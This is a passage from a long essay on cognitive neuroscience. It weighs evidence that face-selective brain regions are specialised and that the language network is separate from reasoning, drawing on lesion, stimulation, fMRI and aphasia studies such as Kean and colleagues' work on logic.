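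A double dissociation can arise without separate systems. In 1995 David Plaut described an artificial network that had learned to read words. Damage to one part impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete words, and damage to another part did the reverse, yet the network had no separate module for either kind. The two parts had different functions, and the two kinds of word relied on those functions to different degrees. A double dissociation therefore shows only that two tasks depend to different degrees on some parts of a system.

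Cases in which one ability is impaired and the other is spared are also unusual. *Congenital prosopagnosia without object agnosia* (Geskin and Behrmann, 2017) reviewed people who had been poor at recognising faces all their lives without any brain damage. Of 238 cases with enough data to judge, about 80% also had trouble recognising objects. The face and object regions are neighbours, so whatever disturbs the growth of one could easily disturb the other, which weakens this overlap as evidence for a shared system. The overlap is still a reason to be wary of treating G.G. or C.K. as typical.

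### Disrupting face and body regions

Magnetic stimulation can test whether a brain region matters without relying on patients with brain injuries. In 2009 David Pitcher and colleagues held a magnetic coil over one of three regions on the right side of the brain while healthy people judged whether two pictures matched. The regions were the occipital face area, the extrastriate body area and an area that responds to the shapes of objects. They did not test the fusiform face area, which is on the underside of the brain, out of the coil's reach.

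Pulses over the face area made people worse at matching faces, but not bodies or objects. Pulses over the body area affected only body matching, and pulses over the object area affected only object matching. Because each region was a control for the other two, a general distraction such as the click of the coil cannot explain the results. *The Extrastriate Body Area and identity processing* cites a similar finding that stimulating the body area made it harder to detect people, but not cars, in natural scenes.

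A few tasks with a few categories can't establish a claim as strong as "needed only for X", though. In a different task, people had to detect faces and objects in high-contrast pictures with no distinct details, and stimulating the occipital face area made them worse at detecting both. Atilgan, Koi and colleagues (2023), in *Functional relevance of the extrastriate body area for visual and haptic object recognition*, registered their plan in advance and found that stimulating the left body area disrupted the recognition of both hands and teapots, compared with cars. Teapots are not body parts, although they are related to hands because people hold them.

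Magnetic pulses may also affect regions far from the coil. *Theta-burst TMS to the posterior superior temporal sulcus decreases resting-state fMRI connectivity* reports that disrupting one face region weakened the links between other, unstimulated regions, such as the amygdala and the fusiform face areas. A drop in performance may therefore result from a disturbance of the whole network.

In 2003 Rossion, Caldara and colleagues described a woman with severe prosopagnosia whose brain injury included the right occipital face area. Her right fusiform face area still responded to faces, but this was evidently not enough for her to recognise people by their faces.

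### Electrical stimulation of the fusiform cortex

In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human temporal cortex*, Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) used electrodes to stimulate 52 sites in the fusiform area, on the underside of the brain, while epilepsy patients looked at a person's face and said whether it changed. One patient reported that an eye "became someone else's" and that the features turned into a cartoon. Sham stimulation, with no current, had no effect.

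| Type of site | Face looked distorted | No change | Share with distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-selective | 6 | 18 | 25% |
| Not face-selective | 3 | 25 | 11% |

The difference is in the expected direction but is weak evidence by itself. If selectivity made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of face-selective sites would occur about 16% of the time. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the three other sites bordered face-selective ones, so the current probably spread to those neighbours. Position made a clearer difference, since all nine distortions came from the 31 sites towards the back of the fusiform gyrus and none from the 21 further forward.

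Stimulating most face-selective sites therefore had no noticeable effect. The current may have been too weak, the rest of the network may have compensated, or those sites may respond to faces without contributing much to how a face looks to the patient. Schrouff and colleagues call the stimulation results anecdotal because the patients had little time and the procedure was less controlled than a laboratory experiment. The main test also used only faces, so it supports the claim that part of the fusiform cortex matters for seeing faces but does not show whether that part matters for anything else.

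### Information in patterns of activity

In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues challenged the method of looking for the category that produces the largest response. They showed people faces, houses, cats, shoes, bottles and other objects, and compared the pattern of activity across many voxels instead of the average. An invented example with three voxels shows the difference.

| | Shoes, first scans | Bottles, first scans | Unknown object, later scan |
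|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Voxel 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Voxel 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The averages are identical, so the usual measure cannot distinguish shoes from bottles in this patch. But in the later scan voxel 1 is above the average and voxel 2 is below it, as they were for shoes, so the object was probably a shoe. Haxby and colleagues could use this method to identify what people were looking at even after leaving out the voxels that responded most to the category being viewed. They concluded that information about faces and objects is spread widely and overlaps.

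This combines two objections, that there may be information about faces outside the face regions and that there may be information about objects inside them. Schrouff and colleagues tested the first with recordings from 357 sites in eight patients. Using every site, their software could tell faces from other pictures in all eight patients. Without the face-selective sites, it succeeded in only two. A version that selected a small set of sites did about as well as one that used them all, and it relied heavily on the face-selective ones. However, electrodes sample far fewer places than a scanner and could miss a faint pattern spread over the whole area.

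Kanwisher replies to the second objection by saying that the brain may not use all the information an experimenter can extract. Ma De Sousa, in *Are specific areas in the brain responsible for specific thoughts and behavior*, describes a patient who looked at various things while doctors stimulated his fusiform face area. A person's face turned into a cartoon. A box or a ball kept its appearance, but a face seemed to appear on top of it. If the area helped him see boxes, one would expect the box to change too. Still, this is one patient, and adding a burst of activity to a region is a crude way to find out what its normal activity does.

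### Faces or expertise

Adults are experts at recognising faces, so perhaps the face area is for expertise rather than for faces specifically. In 1999 Isabel Gauthier and colleagues trained people to tell individual greebles apart and found that the face area's response to greebles grew. In 2000 they reported that it responded more to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts.

C.K. seems to be a counterexample to the expertise account. Before his accident he could identify most of the aircraft in a standard reference book, and he had collected thousands of toy soldiers since childhood. Afterwards he scored at chance with aircraft and could tell a Roman soldier from a Greek one only by touch, although he was still an expert at faces. A defender of that account could answer that recognising an aircraft takes both systems, so losing the object system was enough to ruin the ability.

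Patients with the opposite loss are harder to explain this way. Moscovitch and colleagues cite people with prosopagnosia who could still tell apart similar cars, glasses or sheep. The man who could recognise his sheep took up farming after the stroke that caused his prosopagnosia, so he acquired this expertise without a working face system. The scans of bird and car experts may show that the face area can become active when someone looks closely at a favourite subject, but they don't show that the expert needs it.

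### A general code for objects

The map of objects that Pinglei Bao and colleagues proposed in 2020 poses a different challenge. If face patches are just the part of a general map that represents round, lifelike things, their cells should encode faces and shoes in the same way. In 2023, Kasper Vinken and colleagues reported supporting evidence that how cells in and around macaque face patches responded to objects without faces predicted how strongly those cells preferred faces.

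Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described every image with 60 numbers from an artificial network trained to recognise objects. For each cell, they then calculated the axis along which its firing rate rises, once from the faces and once from the objects. If cells use a general code, the two axes should match.

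The face and object axes matched only between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, when both pointed towards the part of the space where faces are. A cell needs this direction to detect that something is a face. Then, within 20 milliseconds, the face axes of many cells turned away from their initial direction, while the object axes did not move. In the middle face patch, 62% of cells clearly reversed direction along the two main dimensions.

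In an invented example of such a switch, a cell's firing rate is 20 plus 5 times the picture's position along an axis. The axis is initially (1, 0) for both faces and objects, then changes to (−0.6, 0.8) for faces only.

| Picture | Position | Early rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | (3, 1) | 35 | 15 |
| Face B | (2, 2) | 30 | 22 |
| Shoe | (−2, 1) | 10 | 10 |

Early on, the cell fires much faster for either face than for the shoe, and fastest for face A. Later it fires fastest for face B. In the real recordings, the later activity also improved Shi and colleagues' reconstructions of the face the monkey had seen.

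Bao's and Vinken's groups therefore seem to be right only about the first tenth of a second. The finding is stronger evidence that face patches are specialised than a large response alone would be, because the computation itself changes when the input is a face. How many cells count as face-selective also depends heavily on the definition. By Shi and colleagues' criterion, only about 55% of the cells in the middle patch were face-selective, compared with 97% in the 2006 recordings from the same patch.

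### Reuse and the case against localisation

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued that evolution and learning put old brain circuits to new uses, so that most regions serve several functions. His evidence was a survey of 1,469 fMRI experiments, which divided the cortex into 66 areas and the tasks into eleven domains, including vision, memory, language and reasoning. A typical area was active in tasks from nine of the eleven domains. Ma De Sousa gives the smaller example of the temporo-parietal junction, which becomes active when people think about someone's beliefs but also plays a part in attention.

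The survey's areas are so large that they weaken its evidence. Each area, one sixty-sixth of the cortex, is far larger than the fusiform face area and could contain several specialised patches. The survey also combined results from different people, which blurs small regions further. Finer maps of individual brains have shown that some apparent overlaps, such as the one between responses to faces and bodies in the fusiform gyrus, come partly from coarse measurement. Finer maps may not remove every overlap, and the teapot result suggests that some reuse is real.

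Some researchers would go further and abandon localisation as a guide to the brain. In 2024 Stephanie Noble and colleagues called for "anti-localizationism", arguing that small fMRI studies detect only the largest effects and so make widespread activity look like a few isolated spots. Recordings from inside the brain partly support this argument, as Rossion and colleagues found face-selective activity well beyond the patches that scans usually show.

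But although responses to faces were widespread, the same recordings had a clear peak in the right fusiform gyrus, while responses to houses were nearer the midline and responses to written words were mostly on the left. In the damage and stimulation studies, disturbing some places also affected face perception much more than disturbing others. Anti-localisationists have a good case against maps that leave the rest of the brain blank, but a much weaker one against the idea that some regions matter more than others for a given ability.

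### The sense that step 1 needs

Step 1 of the argument holds that much of what the human brain does intelligently is the *work* of regions *specialised* for something other than language. An ability is a region's work only if the region contributes to it, so a strong response in a scanner is not enough. The region is specialised in the relevant way only if it contributes much more to that ability than to language. Step 1 does not require a face region to respond only to faces, to be needed only for faces or to work without outside information.

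Several of the disputes therefore matter less to step 1 than to neuroscientists. A region that handled faces, birds and cars would support step 1 just as well as one that handled only faces. C.K.'s case supports it too, even though nobody knows exactly where his injury was. He could discuss history and explain his own condition but could not find his coffee, so his intact language did not enable him to recognise objects by sight.

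The argument would be weaker if it required modules to be fully isolated. Fodor doubted that reasoning is modular, because a person deciding what to believe may draw on anything they know. If step 1 were about encapsulated modules, it would cover seeing a face but not working out what to do next, which has a better claim to be called intelligent.

In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban define modules by functional specialisation, which is closer to what step 1 needs. They compare modules to organs. The liver and the eye share hardly any features, but each has a structure suited to its job. On their view, a system may have access to much information and still process only the kind it is built for, so even reasoning could be modular. *Back to the Fodor-modules* objects that such a loose notion is uninformative. The word "module" does add little under this definition, but evidence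 could still refute a claim of specialisation. For instance, if Lashley had been right about the cortex, the site of an injury would hardly matter.

Reuse is the one objection that could still seriously weaken the argument, if a region's uses include language. In Anderson's survey, language tasks produced more scattered activity than tasks of any other kind. Hardly anyone thinks the fusiform face area parses sentences, but the multiple demand network is a harder case. It is not specialised for any one kind of task, and it probably does much of the brain's most intelligent work. Step 1 as worded leaves that work out. It would be easier to defend if it referred to regions that contribute little to language, whether or not they are specialised for something else.

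## The separation of language from reasoning in the adult brain

Step 2 of the argument holds that different brain regions handle language and reasoning, and that reasoning survives the destruction of the language regions. Researchers can test the first claim by scanning healthy people and the second by studying people with severe aphasia. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) did both in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT and Rosemary Varley's group at University College London produced the paper, as well as much of the earlier evidence.

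### Finding the language network

Researchers find the language regions with a localiser, as they do the face area. *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. A person in the scanner reads sentences and lists of non-words (pronounceable strings such as "bizby" and "mape"). Each sequence has twelve words or non-words, which appear one at a time for just under half a second each. After each sequence, the person sees a drawing of a hand and presses a button, which helps them stay alert. Two runs take about twelve minutes. The voxels that respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words make up that person's language network.

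Reading a non-word involves seeing letters and working out how they sound, but not finding a meaning or fitting the word into a sentence. The comparison therefore removes most of the activity from seeing and sounding out text. Other versions compare ordinary speech with speech played backwards, or passages from *Alice in Wonderland* with recordings too degraded to understand. These comparisons identify almost the same core regions.

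*The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews research on the brain's language network, whose core consists of five areas, three in the left frontal lobe and two along the left temporal lobe. These areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, and when people speak or type. They respond most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to non-words, so both word meanings and the combining of words contribute to the response. Grammatical sentences made of non-words ("The flumpy blork was clooding...") produce a stronger response than lists of non-words.

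The language network seems to do little with what a text is about. It responds as strongly to a string of unrelated sentences as to a connected passage. In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, Fedorenko calls the network "a glorified parser" and says that grammatical nonsense, such as Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", produces as strong a response as a sensible sentence.

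Fedorenko excludes Broca's area from the language network and regards it as a region that plans the movements of speech, since it is just as active when someone utters nonsense. On this view, Broca's patient Tan is a weaker precedent for step 2 than he first appears, because a man who cannot articulate words may still have his language. Damage to one small part of the language network tends to heal fairly quickly. Severe and lasting aphasia usually takes a large injury, which is likely to destroy other abilities as well, so patients who have lost language and little else are rare.

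### Arithmetic, music and some exceptions

In the data that Fedorenko and colleagues review, the brain's language network responds at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else tested. The other tasks included arithmetic, remembering locations, listening to music, looking at faces and gestures, and working out what someone believes. Most produced little or no response.

Language regions sometimes respond to tasks that do not involve language. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* reports that one language region, in the left middle frontal gyrus, responded to arithmetic and memory tasks, while the others did not. Judging the meaning of pictures also activates the language network somewhat. People with severe aphasia can still make these judgements normally, so Fedorenko and colleagues suspect that the activity is a by-product that the task does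 not depend on.

The boundaries of the network have also changed. Early versions included an area in the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, which responds more to sentences than to non-words. Fedorenko's group later dropped it because its activity was less closely linked to that of the other areas, it was not sensitive to complex grammar, and it responded strongly to meaningful material other than language. Only the last reason concerns selectivity, but removing a region partly for that reason makes the remaining areas look more selective as a group.

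Music is more contentious than arithmetic, because a melody has a hierarchical structure somewhat like a sentence's. Kunert, Willems and colleagues (2015), in *Music and Language Syntax Interact in Broca's Area*, scanned people as they listened to sung sentences and found that the demands of harmony and grammar interacted in Broca's area. That part of the frontal lobe contains several small regions with different functions, including some that respond to difficulty of any kind. The interaction could therefore occur even if the language network does not respond to music, but it could also mean that language and music share some processing that simpler comparisons miss.

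### Networks for difficult problems, other minds and physical events

Researchers identify the multiple demand network with its own localiser, a task in which people watch squares light up in a grid of twelve and remember which ones they saw. Four squares light up one at a time in the easier version, and eight light up in pairs in the harder one. Voxels that respond more to the harder version are counted as part of the network. Damage to the network lowers fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so it probably does more than respond to effort.

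Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, used both localisers to study how people read programs. Code is a good test case because it has words, grammar and nested structure, and programmers learn it much as they learn a foreign language. In the main experiment, 24 people read short Python programs and predicted their output. They also read English problems that required the same operations, such as adding up the first three numbers in a list. Another 19 people did the equivalent with ScratchJr, a children's programming language that uses pictures instead of text.

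The multiple demand network responded strongly to code on both sides of the brain, and more strongly than to the matching English problems. The language network responded more strongly to the English problems than to code. Its response to Python was greater than its response to non-words, but its response to ScratchJr was not. Replacing the variable names with Japanese ones made no difference, even for people who knew no Japanese, so familiar English words in the programs do not explain the response to Python. The language network may therefore contribute a little to reading Python, though far less than to reading English. In another laboratory, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned 15 expert programmers. Code activated frontal and parietal areas distinct from the language network. These areas overlapped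 with those for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics.

A different set of regions, the theory of mind network, becomes active when people think about what others believe or want. In the key experiment, published in 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Kanwisher compared stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs, as Marvi and colleagues later did. Both kinds require the reader to track an inaccurate version of the world, but only the false-belief stories involve somebody's mind, and they produced the stronger response in the temporo-parietal junction. According to *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), this network responds neither to language as such nor to difficult tasks without social content.

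People also predict how objects will move. In 2016 Jason Fischer and colleagues showed volunteers films of unstable towers of blocks and asked either where the blocks would fall or which colour was more common. The question about falling produced more activity in frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain. Researchers disagree about whether these regions form a network of their own. Ivanova and colleagues gave physical prediction as an example of what the multiple demand network supports, while Kean and colleagues treat the two systems as distinct. This disagreement doesn't affect step 2, since neither system is the language network.

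### Logic in the scanner

Logic is a harder test of whether reasoning is separate from language than arithmetic or falling blocks, because logical arguments are normally stated in sentences and many philosophers have thought that reasoning consists of manipulating something like sentences. Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults, most of whom did more than one of three tasks.

The induction task required people to find a hidden rule. For example, they saw that the list 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7 and that 6, 8 becomes 8, 6, 8, and had to work out what 8, 4, 2 becomes. The rule is to write the list backwards and then forwards, using the first number only once, so the answer is 2, 4, 8, 4, 2. After eight problems with the same rule, people saw a diagram of the rule and applied it to two more lists. Subtracting the brain activity measured while people applied the rule from the activity measured while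 they searched for it should leave the activity due to discovering it.

The deduction task used three-sentence arguments, which Kean and colleagues call syllogisms. In an easy one, the premises might be that if a block is large then it is blue, and that the block is large. It follows that the block is blue. In a hard one, the second premise is that the block is not blue, and people have to reason backwards to conclude that it is not large. In half of the arguments, non-words replaced the key terms.

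In the matrix task, people looked at four geometric patterns and picked the one that did not belong. They could solve the easy puzzles at a glance, while the hard ones involved abstract relations between shapes. The table shows the language network's response in each task as a percentage change in the fMRI signal.

| Task | Comparison condition | Response to it | Critical condition | Extra response |
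|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Non-words | 0.74 | Sentences | +1.55 |
| Induction | Applying a known rule | 0.14 | Finding the rule | +0.26 |
| Deduction | Easy syllogisms | 1.94 | Hard syllogisms | −0.04 |
| Matrices | Easy patterns | −0.22 | Hard patterns | +0.15 |

Only sentences and finding a rule had statistically reliable effects, and the effect of finding a rule was about a sixth as large as that of sentences. While people searched for a rule, the language network's total response was 0.40, about half its response to non-words. If the network does contribute to induction, it apparently contributes much less to it than to reading a sentence.

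In the deduction experiment, the language network responded about as strongly to easy and hard syllogisms as to ordinary sentences, because people had to read them. It did not respond more to the harder logic. Kean and colleagues infer that the network processes the sentences while other regions do the deducing. That inference is reasonable, since a system that draws conclusions ought to work harder when they are harder to draw. But comparing hard syllogisms with easy ones cannot rule out a contribution to deduction that the language network makes equally to both.

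The multiple demand network responded strongly when people searched for rules and when they solved hard matrices. Surprisingly, it did not respond more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones, although people were slower and less accurate on the hard ones. A whole-brain search found several other frontal and parietal areas that did respond more to hard syllogisms. Two years earlier, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson had listed logical reasoning among the multiple demand network's functions, and Liu's group had found that formal logic shared areas with code, which they place within the same general system. Different comparisons may account for some of the conflict. Even so, step 2 should not depend on all reasoning happening in one network, because the regions used to discover rules seem to be at least partly separate from those used for deduction.

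### Patients S.A. and G.S.

Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50), with extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes. One had had a stroke and the other a subdural empyema, a pocket of infection between the brain and the skull. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. Neither could reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where either could do the splashing.

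The men did the rule task on paper and moved on to the next rule after four correct answers in a row. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that the patients could also use gestures or a sketch to convey the rules they had found. They then took a standard matrix test, choosing which of five pieces completed a pattern. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26, which are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

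Forty people of similar age without brain damage did the rule task for comparison. The usual test for comparing one patient with a control group is

$$t = \frac{x - m}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/n}}$$

where $x$ is the patient's score, $m$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the controls' scores, and $n$ is the number of controls. With 40 controls, a patient has to score about two standard deviations below average before the test detects a deficit, so "no significant difference" could conceal a moderate one. Here, though, the p-values were above 0.499, which implies that neither man was more than about 0.7 of a standard deviation below average. A moderate deficit on the rule task is still possible, but a severe one is not, and the matrix scores show no sign of any deficit.

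Neither man could read the syllogisms, so neither could attempt them. The matrix test involves some deduction, since people have to eliminate answers that break the pattern, but they must first guess the pattern. The case for separation is therefore strongest for induction, where the evidence from scans and patients agrees. For pure deduction, the case rests mainly on scans, and Kean and colleagues list a non-verbal test of deduction as future work.

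### Earlier cases

Varley's group had already reported in 2005 that three men with aphasia and severe loss of grammar could still add, subtract, multiply and divide. The men could also solve problems with brackets, where the order of operations depends on the structure of the expression. These problems resemble sentences with clauses inside them, so the result counts against the idea that arithmetic depends on grammar for its structure.

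Other patients could still reason about minds. In 2006 Ian Apperly and colleagues reported on a man with severely impaired grammar who passed tests of first-order and second-order false belief. First-order tests require working out where someone will look for an object that has moved without their knowledge, and second-order tests require working out what one person thinks another believes. The man apparently represented such thoughts without putting one sentence inside another, as in "Anna thinks that Ben believes the box is empty", which some theorists had argued was necessary.

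Fedorenko and colleagues list further abilities that some people with severe aphasia retain, including planning, scientific reasoning, finding their way and judging whether events make sense. The cases are not fully independent, because some patients appear in more than one study; S.A., for example, had been taking part in research for over thirty years. But they cover very different kinds of thinking, and scans of healthy people are consistent with them in most cases.

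### Are two patients enough?

Kean and colleagues concede that two patients is a small number, but reply that people with such profound aphasia are rare and that milder cases would be less informative, because a mildly affected patient might be reasoning with whatever language remained. One sound case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason without language, but it doesn't show how often reasoning survives. Researchers may also be more likely to study patients who reason well and to publish their cases.

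The reported tests show that S.A. and G.S. could not use grammar, so their cases are strong evidence against theories in which grammar is the structure of thought. The cases are weaker evidence against a theory in which single words help people keep an idea in mind, unless the patients had lost single words too.

### When language and reasoning fail together

Studies of larger groups of patients give less clear-cut results. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 people who had aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke with 23 who had no aphasia after such a stroke. In one test, Picture Arrangement, participants had to put drawings in order to tell a story. In another, Picture Completion, which needs less reasoning, they had to spot what was missing from a drawing. In a third, they had to match photographs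 of faces.

| Test | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Picture Arrangement | 34.8% | 60.8% |
| Picture Completion | 49.0% | 68.5% |
| Matching faces | 81% | 84% |

After allowing for age, education, time since the stroke and the volume of damaged brain, only the gap in Picture Arrangement was statistically significant. Scores on that test also correlated with comprehension (0.27) and with the ability to repeat phrases (0.28). Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps through inner speech. According to *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, their earlier work linked aphasia to poor performance on a card-sorting test and on visual puzzles, especially puzzles that required people to relate several features at once.

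Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas with other functions, so a single stroke can damage both. A hypothetical group of five patients shows how this could produce a correlation between language and reasoning impairments even if language contributed nothing to reasoning.

| Patient | Language areas destroyed | Reasoning areas destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0% |
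| B | 40% | 0% |
| C | 60% | 20% |
| D | 80% | 40% |
| E | 90% | 0% |

If language and reasoning each depend only on their own brain areas, the correlation between language loss and reasoning loss in this group is still 0.45, because large strokes tend to damage both sets of areas, as in patients C and D. A single case like patient E, who has lost the most language but can still reason perfectly, can therefore be more informative than the correlation.

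The explanation fits Baldo's patients fairly well. Damage averaged 136 cubic centimetres in the group with aphasia and 32 in the other group. Adjusting for volume helps, but two strokes of equal size can destroy different areas. Comprehension also accounts for only about 7% of the variation in Picture Arrangement scores (a correlation of 0.27). And fewer people with aphasia fell into the clinically impaired range on Picture Arrangement (13.5%) than on Picture Completion (18.9%), although Picture Arrangement needs more reasoning. One would expect the opposite if language loss specifically harmed reasoning.

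Still, Baldo and colleagues' main claim is that language *helps* reasoning. The cases of S.A. and G.S. do not refute this, because someone who solves puzzles well without language might solve them even better with it. Other case evidence is also mixed. Baldo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which one of two people with aphasia did badly on Picture Arrangement, though poor eyesight may have been the cause.

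### Blocking inner speech

Researchers also look for a contribution from language using verbal interference experiments, in which volunteers repeat syllables or words to keep their language abilities occupied while they solve a problem. If they do worse than usual, the problem may depend on language. But doing any two things at once is hard, so researchers also need to test the effect of an equally hard distracting task that involves no words.

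Controlling for the difficulty of the distracting tasks has overturned at least one result. Newton and de Villiers found that verbal interference, but not non-verbal interference, disrupted people's reasoning about false beliefs. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* reports that when Dungan and Saxe made the two tasks more equal in difficulty, they were about equally disruptive. The verbal tasks also differ greatly between experiments, a problem that *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* reviews.

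Kean and colleagues add that repeating syllables mainly occupies the areas that plan and perceive speech, not the language network, so interference from it would not show that people think in words and grammar. This is a fair reply to the claim that language is the medium of thought, but silent speech might still help someone remember a number or an instruction halfway through a problem.

### Activity too brief for fMRI

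fMRI is slow, so the scans of logic tasks could have missed a short burst of activity in the language network. Kean and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for such bursts with electrodes inside the brain.

The results from patients largely rule out the possibility that finding a rule requires a burst of activity in the language network, because people whose network no longer worked could still find one. "Either method alone leaves room for alternative explanations," Kean told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*. Even together, the two methods don't rule out a brief contribution from the language network that healthy people use but don't need.

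### Seventeen more language regions

The claim that language has its own network would be less interesting if that network covered half the brain. *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), a reply to the review by Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, objects that the review confines language to a small, fixed set of regions even though modern imaging shows it is spread widely.

Wolna and colleagues, including Fedorenko, searched localiser scans from 772 people for language-responsive regions outside the core areas. They used a more lenient threshold than usual to catch small or weak responses, and searched separately in deep structures where the signal is poor. They counted a region only if it responded to both written and spoken language. They found 17 such regions beyond the core areas and their right-hemisphere counterparts. Seven are in the cortex, including parts of the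 medial frontal lobe and the tips of the temporal lobes. Five are in the cerebellum, and the others are in the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides and in the left thalamus.

Fedorenko saw some of this activity early in her career. She told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that there had been "a huge amount of resistance" to including it in her papers, from people who thought they already knew which areas were for language. The neat left-sided network described in the literature therefore partly reflects convention.

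The ten new language-selective regions are small, however. All the language-selective tissue in the cortex and cerebellum came to about 22 cubic centimetres per person, or roughly 3.5% of the brain's grey matter. The five core areas on the left made up 15 cubic centimetres and their counterparts on the right nearly 4, which leaves little more than 3 for the new regions.

Fourteen of the 17 regions responded more to language than to remembering squares on a grid. This was the study's only non-linguistic task, and Wolna and colleagues note that some regions may prove less selective when tested against other tasks. The hippocampus is an obvious candidate because a sentence can bring a scene or an event to mind, whereas a list of non-words or a grid of squares rarely does. It may therefore be responding to the memory instead of the words. Wolna and colleagues make a similar point about the amygdala,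 which can respond to a horror story without being a language region.

The discovery of 17 language regions beyond the five core areas slightly weakens the evidence for this separation. Kean and colleagues measured only the core areas during logic tasks, so nobody has shown that the other 17 are inactive while people reason. Many of them probably also survived in S.A. and G.S., whose injuries were in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The two men could therefore have used what was left of their extended language network to find hidden rules. But they could not tell from a sentence whether the diver or the dolphin did the splashing, so if they did reason this way, they did it without the grammar that theories of linguistic thought usually rely on.

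### Is language mainly for communication?

Fedorenko and colleagues combined much of this evidence in a 2024 *Nature* paper, published before the logic study and the search for further regions. They argue that language is not necessary for any tested form of thought, that it is not sufficient for thought, and that its main function in modern humans is communication.

The evidence from patients and scans supports the claim about necessity, with the reservations about deduction and single words. The paper describes the language regions as "largely 'silent'" during all the kinds of thinking tested so far. "Largely" is accurate because the regions did respond to Python, to the meaning of pictures and, in the later study, to the search for rules.

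To argue that language is not sufficient for thought, they point to people whose thinking is impaired while their language is mostly intact, as can happen in schizophrenia, in some genetic disorders and after some brain injuries. Together with the aphasia cases, this forms a double dissociation between language and thought. One of their examples, Down syndrome, fits less well because it often involves marked difficulty with grammar. Their claim is also limited to human brains, in which a working language system doesn't guarantee good reasoning, and doesn't cover what a much more powerful language processor could do.

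The argument about communication relies on different evidence, the design of languages themselves. Common words tend to be short, which saves effort. Languages also tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. Researchers can measure this by adding up the distances between all the linked words in a sentence. In "Sam threw out the old sofa", "threw" is one word away from "out" and four from "sofa", and the total over all the links is 9. In "Sam threw the old sofa out", the total is 11. In 37 languages, real sentences had shorter totals than the same sentences with their words scrambled. Even ambiguity is useful to speakers, because it lets them reuse short words, and listeners can usually work out the meaning from context. Ambiguity would be strange in a medium for private thought, since people normally know which meaning they have in mind.

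These patterns suggest that the needs of speakers and listeners have shaped languages. They don't show that communication is the main function of language, because a tool shaped for one purpose can be just as valuable for another. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that some of the patterns have other explanations. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that language has no function and that it creates thoughts instead of expressing them. His case draws on aesthetics and on Chomsky's theory of grammar, and it is hard to reconcile with patients who still have plenty of thoughts despite having almost no grammar.

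The philosopher Guy Dove made a more moderate criticism to The New York Times (2024). He accepts that people can think without language but says that language "can be an enhancement", especially for complex subjects. For instance, someone thinking about democracy might rehearse a conversation about it. The experiments have little bearing on that kind of thinking because number rules, matrices and false-belief tests are short problems with definite answers, and researchers can present them without words. It is much harder to test whether a person with no usable language could think through an argument about democracy, because researchers would usually find out by asking the person.

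## How far human thought depends on language

S.A. and G.S. could find hidden rules after losing most of their grammar, but both men had learned a language as children, so their cases don't show how well they would have reasoned if they had never had one. Brain scans of adults don't show this either, because they record which regions are active during a task but not how those regions became able to do it.

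Thought could depend on language in at least three ways. Language might be the medium of thought, so that thinking consists of handling words and sentences. It might be an aid to thinking, as when someone mutters a phone number to remember it. Or it might help children develop mental abilities that later work without it.

The three men Varley's group described in 2005 could multiply and divide despite severe loss of grammar, so they were not doing arithmetic in sentences. But reciting numbers might still have made them faster, and they had probably learned to count by reciting number words.

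| Kind of dependence | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Medium of thought | People who still think well after losing language |
| Aid while thinking | People who do just as well when they cannot use words |
| Building the mind in childhood | People who grew up without language and think as well as anyone else |

Studies of adults with aphasia and brain scans of adults mainly help us learn whether language is the medium of thought. Studying the other two kinds of dependence requires experiments that change which words people can use, and studies of people who had little language as children.

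### The case that language shapes thought

Lupyan and colleagues argue that language transforms how people think. Their argument about people has roughly five parts.

1. People who grow up without a conventional language, or lose the one they had, do worse on some tasks that involve no words.
2. Experiments that give people a useful word, or stop them from using words, change how well they do such tasks.
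3. So language affects thinking that is not itself linguistic.
4. The separation of brain regions does not refute this, because one system can influence another without being part of it.
5. Language has these effects because a vocabulary contains thousands of abstractions that earlier speakers worked out and that few people could invent alone.

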